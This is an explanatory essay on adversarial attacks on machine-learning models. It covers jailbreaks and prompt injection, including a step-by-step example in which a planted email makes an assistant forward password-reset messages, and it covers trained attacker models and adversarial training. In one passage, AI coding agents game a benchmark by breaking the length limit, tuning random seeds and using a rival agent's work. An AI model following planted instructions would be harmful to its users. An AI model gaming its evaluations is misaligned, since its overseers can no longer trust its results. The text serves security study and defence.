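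It makes sense for a company that runs a detector to test it first against cropped logos and text hidden in images, and then against optimised attacks. The latter remain useful because they show how badly the detector can fail, and because the difference between guessing and computing an attack is partly one of efficiency. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same search as one who has them, but would try changes at random. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a tweet quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the expense lies in building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not in the optimisation. Attackers' habits could therefore change if such tools became cheap.

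The phishing study also shows how hard it can be to apply NIST's definition to real data. Cropping a logo to get past a detector is an evasion attack, even if it takes little skill, because it is deliberate and exploits what the model learned about logos. But most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training set. Some of the people who made them may have wanted to confuse the detector, while others may just have designed an unusual page, and the page alone isn't enough to tell which.

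## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: attacks on language models

The definition of evasion as a small change that leaves the correct label intact fits attacks on language models badly. It requires each input to have a correct label, as in phishing detection, where a web page either is phishing or isn't.

Most prompts have no single correct reply. There are many good ways to summarize an article, for example. So researchers who test an attack cannot check the reply against a label, and need a person or another model to judge whether the attacker got what they wanted. These judges make mistakes and disagree, so an attack's measured success rate depends partly on the judge.

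Text is also discrete. A pixel's value can rise from 0.50 to 0.51, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "meeting" to "prize", so an attacker cannot follow the gradient in small steps. The attacker can still use gradients to choose which words to replace, but then has to test the replacements. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried three kinds of automated attack on defences for language models. Willison notes in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) that the gradient-based kind was the least effective.

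A small change to a text can also be a large change in meaning, since deleting "not" may reverse a sentence. In any case, attackers seldom need the change to be small. A doctored stop sign has to look normal to passers-by, whereas a prompt can be several pages of nonsense if only the model will read it. The attacker's problem therefore becomes

$$\max_{x\in X}\;\Pr\big[J(r)=1\big],\qquad r\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

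Here X is the set of texts the attacker can put in front of the model, r is a reply drawn from the model's probability distribution over replies, and J is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the attack worked. The formula no longer includes the correct label y or the budget ε. The attacker maximises a probability because a model may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth.

When the attacker wants forbidden material, J also depends on what the developer forbids. Misreading a stop sign is an error no matter who owns the car, but explaining how to find flaws in a router is a failure only if the model's developer forbids it. Vassilev and colleagues can classify attack techniques without listing the forbidden topics, because the same techniques work against many different restrictions, but individual cases are harder to classify.

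In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak of Fable. According to accounts collected by Willison (2026), researchers gave the model code with known or planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked, and the researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic called this a potential narrow jailbreak, while Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the government's report, considered it ordinary defensive work. People could agree on what the model had produced and still disagree about whether it was a jailbreak.

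### Jailbreaks: the user against the developer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards forbid. The user is the attacker, and the target is the developer's restrictions. Any further harm depends on what the user does with the answer, and usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the owner of a router the user breaks into.

Vassilev and colleagues group the manual techniques by the weakness in safety training that they exploit. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and some attackers write prompts that bring these two aims into conflict. They may assign the model a character to play or impose rules of style that leave no room for a refusal. Other attackers exploit the difference between the vast range of text a model learns from and the much narrower range used to teach it to refuse. The model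 may understand a request in a rare language or a simple cipher without having learned to refuse it.

An attacker can also start with harmless questions and escalate over several turns. Much of this work is now automated, with one model writing prompts, a second answering them and a third judging the answers. Some attackers train a model specially to write the prompts. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and stock role-play rarely work any more on the leading models of 2026, where most successful jailbreaks come from attackers who reword the request after each refusal.

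### Prompt injection: instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It is direct if the attacker types it into the application, and indirect if the attacker plants it in material the model reads, such as a web page or a document.

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, illustrates direct injection with a translation app in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). The app's developer writes an instruction to translate the following text into French, and the program adds whatever the user types. A user who tells the model to write a pirate poem instead may get the poem. This user is working against the developer, as in a jailbreak, though the poem breaks no safety rule. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third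 party, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim is often the user.

These attacks are possible because a language model receives instructions and data in the same input. An application joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts how the sequence continues. The model can therefore follow instructions in a document even when there is no attacker. In 2024 somebody built a chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it about the meaning of life. It answered as a witty gerbil because it had retrieved release notes containing an example prompt that told a model to pretend to be one.

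The single channel explains less about jailbreaks than about injections. Developers train many restrictions into a model's parameters, so there may be no competing text for a user to override. To get around those restrictions, the user has to find a gap in the training.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that take commands in the language SQL. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text, such as a surname, into a template. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database reveal or delete its records. Both attacks exploit the same mistake by the developer, who combines trusted instructions with untrusted text.

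Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never executes that text. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict the next token and do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can lower the risk by labelling the data, training the model to give instructions priority or scanning for attacks. But none of these measures builds that distinction into the underlying technology, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

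David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Its developers should therefore assume that it will sometimes obey an attacker, and they should use ordinary software to limit what it can do. At worst, an injection can then do roughly as much harm as the attacker could do by using the model's tools directly.

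One objection is that chat models do receive markers showing where the developer's text, the user's text and the model's own reasoning begin and end. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell and summarised by Willison, reports that models identify the source of a text largely by its style. A user could get forbidden help by falsely stating, in the style of a model's private reasoning, that policy allowed the request. When the researchers changed the style of these passages but kept the meaning, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The result supports David C's view, because attackers can imitate the style even if they cannot forge the markers.

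### An email assistant reads a planted message

Suppose Ana, a bookkeeper at a small firm, uses an assistant that can search, read, send and delete her email. This adapts an example Willison has used for years.

1. An attacker sends Ana an email. Part of it addresses the assistant and tells it to find messages about password resets, forward them to an outside address and delete the traces.
2. Ana asks for a summary of her unread mail. The application joins the system prompt, her request and the text of the emails into one sequence.
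3. The model continues the sequence as if the planted passage were part of its task, and produces a search command. The application runs the search and adds the results to the sequence.
4. The model produces commands to forward the messages and delete the traces. The application runs these too, with Ana's permissions.
5. Ana reads a normal-looking summary.

If one of the forwarded messages contains a working reset link, the attacker can use it to take over Ana's account, and her firm may lose money or customers' data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version that spreads like a worm, in which the planted text also includes an instruction for the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

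Ana did nothing wrong, and the attacker never used the assistant. The assistant also produced nothing that a safety policy would normally forbid, since Ana might well ask it to forward an email herself. Willison warns that a filter trained on known jailbreaks could block a request for a napalm recipe but let the planted email through. The command to forward was wrong only because of who gave it, and the single channel does not reliably preserve that information.

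The theft needs three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents the theft, but the third is easy to overlook. Even if the assistant can't send email, its replies may be able to display images from the web. Planted instructions can then make it include an image whose address contains the private data, and Ana's computer sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Willison lists 14 reports of this flaw between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot.

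Programming agents can also meet all three conditions. The security company Invariant Labs put instructions in a public comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent with access to the owner's private projects read the comment and published descriptions of those projects, including one with plans for a move to South America.

Planted instructions can harm people other than the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the employer's screening system approve it. This harms the employer and may also harm a better candidate. Other planted instructions are meant only to disrupt, for instance by telling a model that it is not allowed to use its search tool.

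### Conflicting names for the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks by the attacker's position. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the model's main user. A jailbreak is one kind of direct prompting attack, while indirect prompt injection is a separate class. This scheme is useful for planning a defence because it shows what access the attacker needs and who is likely to be harmed.

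Their terms are less clear-cut than the scheme. They define direct prompt injection as an attack in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. Many chat products have a system prompt, so jailbreaking such a product would often count as direct prompt injection too. They also list jailbreaking among indirect injection techniques, although by their definition only the main user can jailbreak a model.

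In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by how much of the safeguards an attack defeats. They describe a prompt injection as usually meant to produce a harmful or incorrect output from one query, and a jailbreak as meant to dismantle the safety mechanisms entirely. One of their examples of prompt injection, which most people would call a jailbreak, is a user who got a list of problematic websites from ChatGPT by claiming to want to avoid them.

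This usage reflects severity. A developer should worry more about a method that defeats every restriction than about a trick that works for one question, and Anthropic made a similar distinction when it called the June 2026 case narrow and not universal. But under this usage, Ana's attacker and the user who wanted the list fall under the same name, even though they have different victims and call for different defences. It is also unclear how to classify a trick that defeats half of the restrictions.

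In a third usage, jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers who told Gemini that it was a security expert, to get help finding flaws in routers and other devices, and called this persona-based jailbreaking "a simple form of prompt injection". Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, notes that two widely used catalogues of threats, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaks the same way. This usage is simple and reflects that both attacks manipulate a model through crafted text. But when the term covers both, a buyer who sees "prompt injection protection" on a product cannot tell whether it would have helped Ana.

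Willison wants to keep the terms separate. He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for subverting the safety filters built into a model. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection but changed his mind after an online discussion.

The usages classify four cases as follows.

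| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets one forbidden answer through a false story | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
| A user removes all of a chatbot's restrictions | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| A user makes a translation app write a poem | Direct prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| A planted email makes an assistant forward messages | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |

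Willison's usage is the most useful for choosing the right defence, but he admits that the two categories overlap. Developers commonly put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides those rules is both injecting a prompt and jailbreaking the model. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt further improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

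Part of Willison's argument is also out of date. In 2024 he argued that jailbreaks mostly led to embarrassing screenshots, and he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. The hackers in Google's report had more serious aims. Jailbreaks are no longer obviously harmless, but they and prompt injection still need different names.

The right defence depends on whom the attack targets. If a user bypasses the developer's restrictions, the developer needs better restrictions or closer monitoring of accounts. If a third party uses the model against its user, better refusals will do little, and the developer has to limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text.

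### How often the attacks succeed

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the number of attempts and the agent's task. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and TechFeed report results on benchmarks from the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat took its figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. Some of these tests use indirect attacks, in which the attacker controls something the agent reads but not the user's request.

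| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Writing code, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
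| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | TechFeed |

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 4.5, p was 0.047, so the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, probably because p is an average over very different situations, some easy to attack and others resistant however often the attacker tries. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate more than tenfold.

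The newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic built it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes because its models had nearly reached the limit of the old one. The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, so they are hard to compare directly, but the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was measured on a single benchmark. Anthropic also produced that result itself, on a test it helped design.

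Safeguards around a model can greatly reduce how often attacks on browser agents succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attacks succeeded in 129 test environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that two months later, the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios.

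These are large improvements, but they don't justify calling the problem solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets on the web, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Attackers also choose their situations and can reach many people with little effort. If an email that worked 0.2% of the time went to a million assistants, about 2,000 would follow its instructions. The results are consistent with David C's argument, which allows for a much lower risk but not for a guarantee.

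When testing a defence, the choice of attacks matters as much as their number. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence stopped every fixed attack in the comparison but let through 99% of the adaptive ones. In a competition, 500 human participants defeated all 12 defences.

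VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports prompt injection results only for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI gives a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. A buyer could convert one into the other, but a score against known attacks gives little idea of how well the model resists an attacker who adapts.

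## Adversarial attack learning: systems trained to produce attacks

Adversarial attack learning here means training a system on many examples until it produces attacks itself. It doesn't include attacks that a person writes by hand, as phishers do when they crop a logo, or attacks that a program searches for afresh on each input, as projected gradient descent does. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt injections in much the same way, into fixed templates, attacks refined by search, and attacks written by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

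### Searching for an attack and learning to attack

A search solves the evasion problem set out earlier: it looks for the permitted change δ to one input x that raises the target's loss L(θ, x+δ, y) the most. When the next input arrives, the search begins again. A learned attacker is a function g with parameters φ of its own, which takes any input and returns a change to it. Training looks for the parameters that do best on average over many inputs:

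$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta, x+g_\phi(x), y\big)-\lambda\,\|g_\phi(x)\|\Big]$$

Training adjusts only φ and leaves the target's parameters θ fixed. The second term penalizes visible change, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Haldar and Song (2023) draw this distinction formally in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, though they set a hard limit on the size of the change, whereas the formula above uses a penalty. They show that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network can approximate the best possible attack on every input arbitrarily closely. This means that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

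Learning to attack the phishing filter from earlier is easy because the filter is linear. The best change to a phishing message always lowers the first and third features and raises the second and fourth. An attacker who has learned those four directions from one message can apply them to all the others without computing them again. In a deep network, the best change varies from input to input, so g has to be a more complicated function and needs many examples.

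With text, the attacker is usually a language model that writes the attack, and reinforcement learning replaces the gradient of the target's loss. Yin and colleagues state the aim for prompt injection roughly as follows:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,c,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid u,c,a)}\Big[r\big(M(u,\,c\oplus p),\,a\big)\Big]$$

Here u is the user's request, c is the material the target reads, and a is the attacker's goal. The attacker model π writes an injection p that is added to c. The reward r is 1 if the target M's response achieves a and 0 otherwise. This is a black-box method because the attacker needs to see only whether the attack worked.

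### Trained generators for images

The first systems trained to produce attacks altered images. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.6% accurate. They trained ten generators, each meant to make the classifier report a different digit. In one design, the classifier reported the chosen digit for 69.1% of the altered images under the heaviest penalty for visible change and 95.9% under the lightest.

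These generators had mostly learned the weaknesses of a single classifier. One set succeeded 82.5% of the time against its own target but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four other digit classifiers. The rate was 15.7% even against the one that differed from the target only in its starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rates against two classifiers not used in training, from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

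Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017) built a similar generator in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* and called it an "attack learning neural network". This may be the closest existing term to "adversarial attack learning".

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from real ones. The generator has to fool both the discriminator and the target. A generator and discriminator trained against each other form a generative adversarial network. In this term, "adversarial" has another meaning. It describes a contest between two networks that usually belong to the same person, and most generative adversarial networks have nothing to do with attacks. Adding the discriminator raised the attack's success rate on digits from 91.1% to 98.3% under the same limit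 on the change to each pixel.

The main attraction was speed. Once trained, the generator altered 1,000 images in under a hundredth of a second, whereas optimising each image separately took more than three hours. But these times exclude the generator's training, and the fast gradient sign method took only 0.06 seconds. A generator is therefore worth training for someone who wants many strong attacks.

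How well these attacks worked depended heavily on the target. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes an attacker network by Hayes and Danezis that cut a classifier's accuracy on small photographs from 91.4% to 6.8%. Xiao and colleagues won a public black-box contest against an adversarially trained digit classifier, but the classifier still labeled 92.76% of the attacked images correctly.

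### Learning a copy of the target

Attackers also train surrogate models. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and had the target model label them. They trained a surrogate on these labels, altered the inputs in directions that changed the surrogate's output, and queried the target again with the new inputs. Then they computed adversarial examples against the surrogate. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of these examples.

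The surrogate only learns to imitate the target, however, and the attack still comes from a separate gradient search on each input. Xiao and colleagues combined the two ideas by training a generator against a surrogate. Continually updating the surrogate with the target's outputs for the generator's latest images raised the success rate against one digit classifier from 30.7% to 93.4%. Evidently, a surrogate can imitate the target well on ordinary images but poorly on adversarial ones.

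Imitating a large language model is far more expensive. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), only a handful of companies could have built a surrogate for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning avoids this expense because the attacker can practise on the target itself.

### Language models trained to attack other models

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues as an early example of reinforcement learning for automated red teaming. Much of the early work concerned jailbreaks. For example, Jha, Arora and Ganesh fine-tuned a language model to write suffixes that get harmful requests past a target model's safeguards. They report a 94.97% success rate on GPT-3.5.

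Wen and colleagues turned to prompt injection. Their attacker, a language model with 8 billion parameters, receives a goal such as unlocking the user's front door and writes eight versions of an injection. A program puts each version into material that the target reads and checks whether the target carries out the action. Each version then gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

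where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If one version in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training makes the successful text more likely and the rest less likely. But if all eight fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against a well-defended target, nearly every group fails at first.

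The research groups differ mainly in how they train an attacker when few attacks succeed. Wen and colleagues train the attacker against an easy target and a hard one together, so that it has some successes to learn from. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses another model to judge which of two attempts is more likely to work, which gives useful feedback even when both fail. Yin and colleagues encourage varied attacks while successes are rare and give those successes extra weight.

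Wen and colleagues' attacker model achieved none of the test goals against GPT-4o before training and 98% of them afterwards. They report success rates of at least 80% against every target model, but their results show 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% for GPT-5. The table shows how attackers trained against one model performed against others. All of these attackers had also been trained against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

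| Attacker trained against | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 56% | 38% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 24% | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 63% | 18% | 17% | 72% |

Attacks transferred unevenly between models. An attacker trained against GPT-5 often beat GPT-4o, but training against GPT-4o barely helped against GPT-5. So even if attacks developed on other models fail against a provider's model, the provider can't assume it is safe. All four targets are now at least a generation old, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current products.

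Learned attacks carried over to new tasks more reliably than to new models. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to ignore prompt injections, using 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. Against the same model on 13 benchmarks, 12 of them new to the attacker, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average. The best search-based method succeeded 21% of the time, even though it optimised its attack separately for every test case.

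Agents were harder to attack when they had to carry out a whole task. On a benchmark that tests a single decision by an agent, Yin and colleagues' method succeeded on 95% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano. On a benchmark of complete office, banking and travel tasks, where the target has to choose the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient of a payment, it succeeded on 24%. Training the attacker on more varied tasks raised this to 52%, so the lower rate was partly due to limited training.

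The attacks can be simple. Wen and colleagues found that their attacker models often wrapped every goal in the same polite or commanding text. When the researchers rewarded variety, the models tended to change capital letters or add irrelevant text, which raised their variety score without producing new strategies. Even so, three out of four injection detectors missed the attacks, and all four missed them after the models were also trained to evade the detectors.

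### AI agents that devise attack algorithms

In 2026 researchers began to automate the design of search methods too. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent more than 30 published white-box attack algorithms, their results and a program for scoring new ones. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan the next attempt. It wrote programs that search for jailbreaks and injections rather than writing the attacks itself.

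One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that judges whether messages break a safety policy. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The agent's best algorithm got 80% of those requests past the model, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm.

A second experiment tested whether the agent's algorithms would transfer to a different model and task. The agent developed them on three small models, using the artificial task of making a model output random strings of tokens. The best one was then tested, without further development, on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the model Yin and colleagues attacked. It made the model obey an injection in all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm, with its settings tuned automatically, reached 82%. However, the injection only had to make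 the model print one word, which is much easier than making an agent send money to the right account.

Most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. When Opus 4.6 started with only one basic method and internet access, its best loss on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The agents also cheated. One exceeded the permitted attack length and searched for random seeds that happened to work well, which improved its practice score but did not help on the held-out tests. Another found a competing agent's work on the same machines and tried to build on it, until the researchers stopped the run.

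*AutoRISE* (2026) describes a similar loop for jailbreaks. A coding agent edits a program that generates them, a fixed test scores the result against several targets, and the agent keeps or reverts each edit based on the score.

### What counts as learning

A search gathers information about its target. The Boundary Attack, for example, keeps the best input found so far and uses further queries to improve it. This is learning in a loose sense, but it doesn't help the attack on the next input. It therefore makes sense to reserve "learning" for a change in the attacker's own parameters that carries over to new inputs or targets.

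This rule puts the system of Chen and colleagues closer to search, although it uses reinforcement learning, because the parameters it learns serve only one pair of a user's task and an attack goal. For each pair, the system starts from the same pretrained language model and trains it until an attack works or 260 queries run out. The training clearly improves the attacks. On banking tasks against GPT-5-nano, the attack success rate was 36.57%, and it fell to 19.44% when the researchers froze the attacker's parameters and let it use only feedback on earlier attempts. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best attempts so far, reached 13.9%.

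In Chen and colleagues' transfer tests, suffixes optimised against GPT-5-nano succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini when the attack goal stayed the same. The finished text can be reused, but it cannot adapt to a new goal.

The agents of Panfilov and colleagues are harder to classify. Their algorithms carried over to new models better than most trained attackers do, but the improvement came from a growing collection of programs, while the language model behind the agent never changed. Under the rule, this is automated research into search methods, and the resulting attacks are found by search rather than learned. Someone could reasonably object that the agent and its collection form a single system that learned. The advantage of the narrower rule is that researchers can test it by freezing the parameters and measuring how much success is lost.

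Adversarial attack learning refers only to trained systems, although a person who practices jailbreaking also learns a skill that carries over. The term excludes people because anyone can copy a trained system's skill by copying its parameter file. Copies of a trained attacker can run on a thousand machines within an afternoon, while a red team that loses its best tester needs months to train a replacement.

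The victim of an attack often cannot tell whether a trained system produced it, and may not care. Wen and colleagues note that one could discard their trained attacker and keep only its wrapper text, and a defender who received that text could not know that a machine had learned it. The difference matters more once a filter blocks the text, because someone with the trained attacker can resume training against the filter, while someone with only the text needs a new one.

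### The same attacker in different hands

A criminal could use a model trained to produce attacks to write prompt injections against real email assistants. A red team could use the same model to find out which injections work on an assistant, with its owner's consent. A developer could use the injections for adversarial training by adding them, with the correct responses, to the target's training data. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) surveys generative models as tools for both attack and defence.

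Attack and defence networks can use almost the same mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues paired their attack network with a "defense learning neural network", which cleans up doctored images before they reach the classifier. Each network's loss has one term for staying close to the original image and another for the classifier's error, which the attack network is trained to increase and the defence network to reduce.

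Many people who train attackers do so to test defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each target, and measured the attacker's success with and without the paper's defence. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an injection on a recipe page that asks an agent to transfer $500. The defended and undefended versions of a model both refused the original injection. An attacker trained with Wen and colleagues' method then got the undefended version to make the transfer, but failed against the defended one. This is a single case, but the original injection would have shown no difference between the two versions.

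Yin and colleagues' results fit the pattern that Nasr and colleagues found with adaptive attacks. Fixed templates succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B at most 7% of the time on average, far less often than the trained attacker.

Publishing a trained attacker, or the code to make one, also helps criminals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes deployed agents easier to attack, since it needs only queries and a small model. Panfilov and colleagues see limited potential for serious misuse of theirs, partly because their algorithms need white-box access. That requirement protects closed models, but not a company whose filter is a model with public parameters. Both targets in their main experiments were models of this kind.

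Defenders have some practical advantages. They can query their own model as often as they like, read its internal signals and check whether the user's task still succeeded. A criminal who practises on a commercial service has to send it many failed attacks, and the provider may notice and close the account. Practising on an open model avoids that risk, but the attacks may not transfer to the commercial service.

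The parameters of a trained attack model don't show which systems its owner used it against or whether the owners of those systems had agreed. An investigator who found the model on someone's laptop would need other evidence to establish both.

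## Adversarial training: teaching a model to resist attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks their own model, then adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the attacked inputs, which keep their correct labels. The developer repeats both steps many times. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early version that used the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that most later work uses.

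### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the data:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

This puts no direct constraint on how the model treats an input that is close to x but not in the data. Mądry and colleagues therefore begin with a threat model. They write S for the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance every δ that moves no pixel by more than ε. Then they ask for parameters that do well even if the attacker picks the worst change in S for each input:

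$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the evasion problem from earlier, with the model's parameters fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked input.

If a developer could bring this quantity close to zero, hardly any permitted change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used to find it. That would be much better than resisting only a list of known attacks. But this protection depends on finding the true inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network.

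For the linear phishing filter, the inner maximum has a formula. As in the worked attack, the score s of a phishing message falls by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With the logistic loss, a standard choice for two-way classifiers, the worst-case loss on that message is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

The developer can lower it by raising the scores of phishing messages or by shrinking the weights, which limits how much the attacker can change a score.

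For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To see how much this matters, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The local maxima lay far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks won't find points with much higher loss. The experiment is good evidence for this, though it can't rule out a rare, isolated point where the loss is far higher.

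The outer step raises another difficulty, because the worst input changes whenever the parameters do. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem lets the developer treat that input as fixed when computing the gradient of the loss, and the gradient still gives a direction that improves the whole objective. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because deep networks are not quite smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in experiments the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily.

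### The algorithm

The method of Mądry and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Set the parameters θ to random values.
2. Take a batch of m labelled examples (x, y) from the training data.
3. For each example, choose a random starting change δ within the limit ε.
4. Repeat K times, with θ fixed: δ ← Π_ε(δ + α sign ∇ₓL(θ, x+δ, y)). This is the attack.
5. With every δ now fixed, update the parameters: θ ← θ − η · (average of ∇_θL(θ, x+δ, y) over the batch). This is the training.
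6. Return to line 2, and stop when the loss on attacked examples no longer falls.

For small colour photographs, they used K = 7 steps of size α = 2 and a limit of ε = 8, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 255. Other versions mix attacked and clean examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave those images a weight of 0.3 in the loss.

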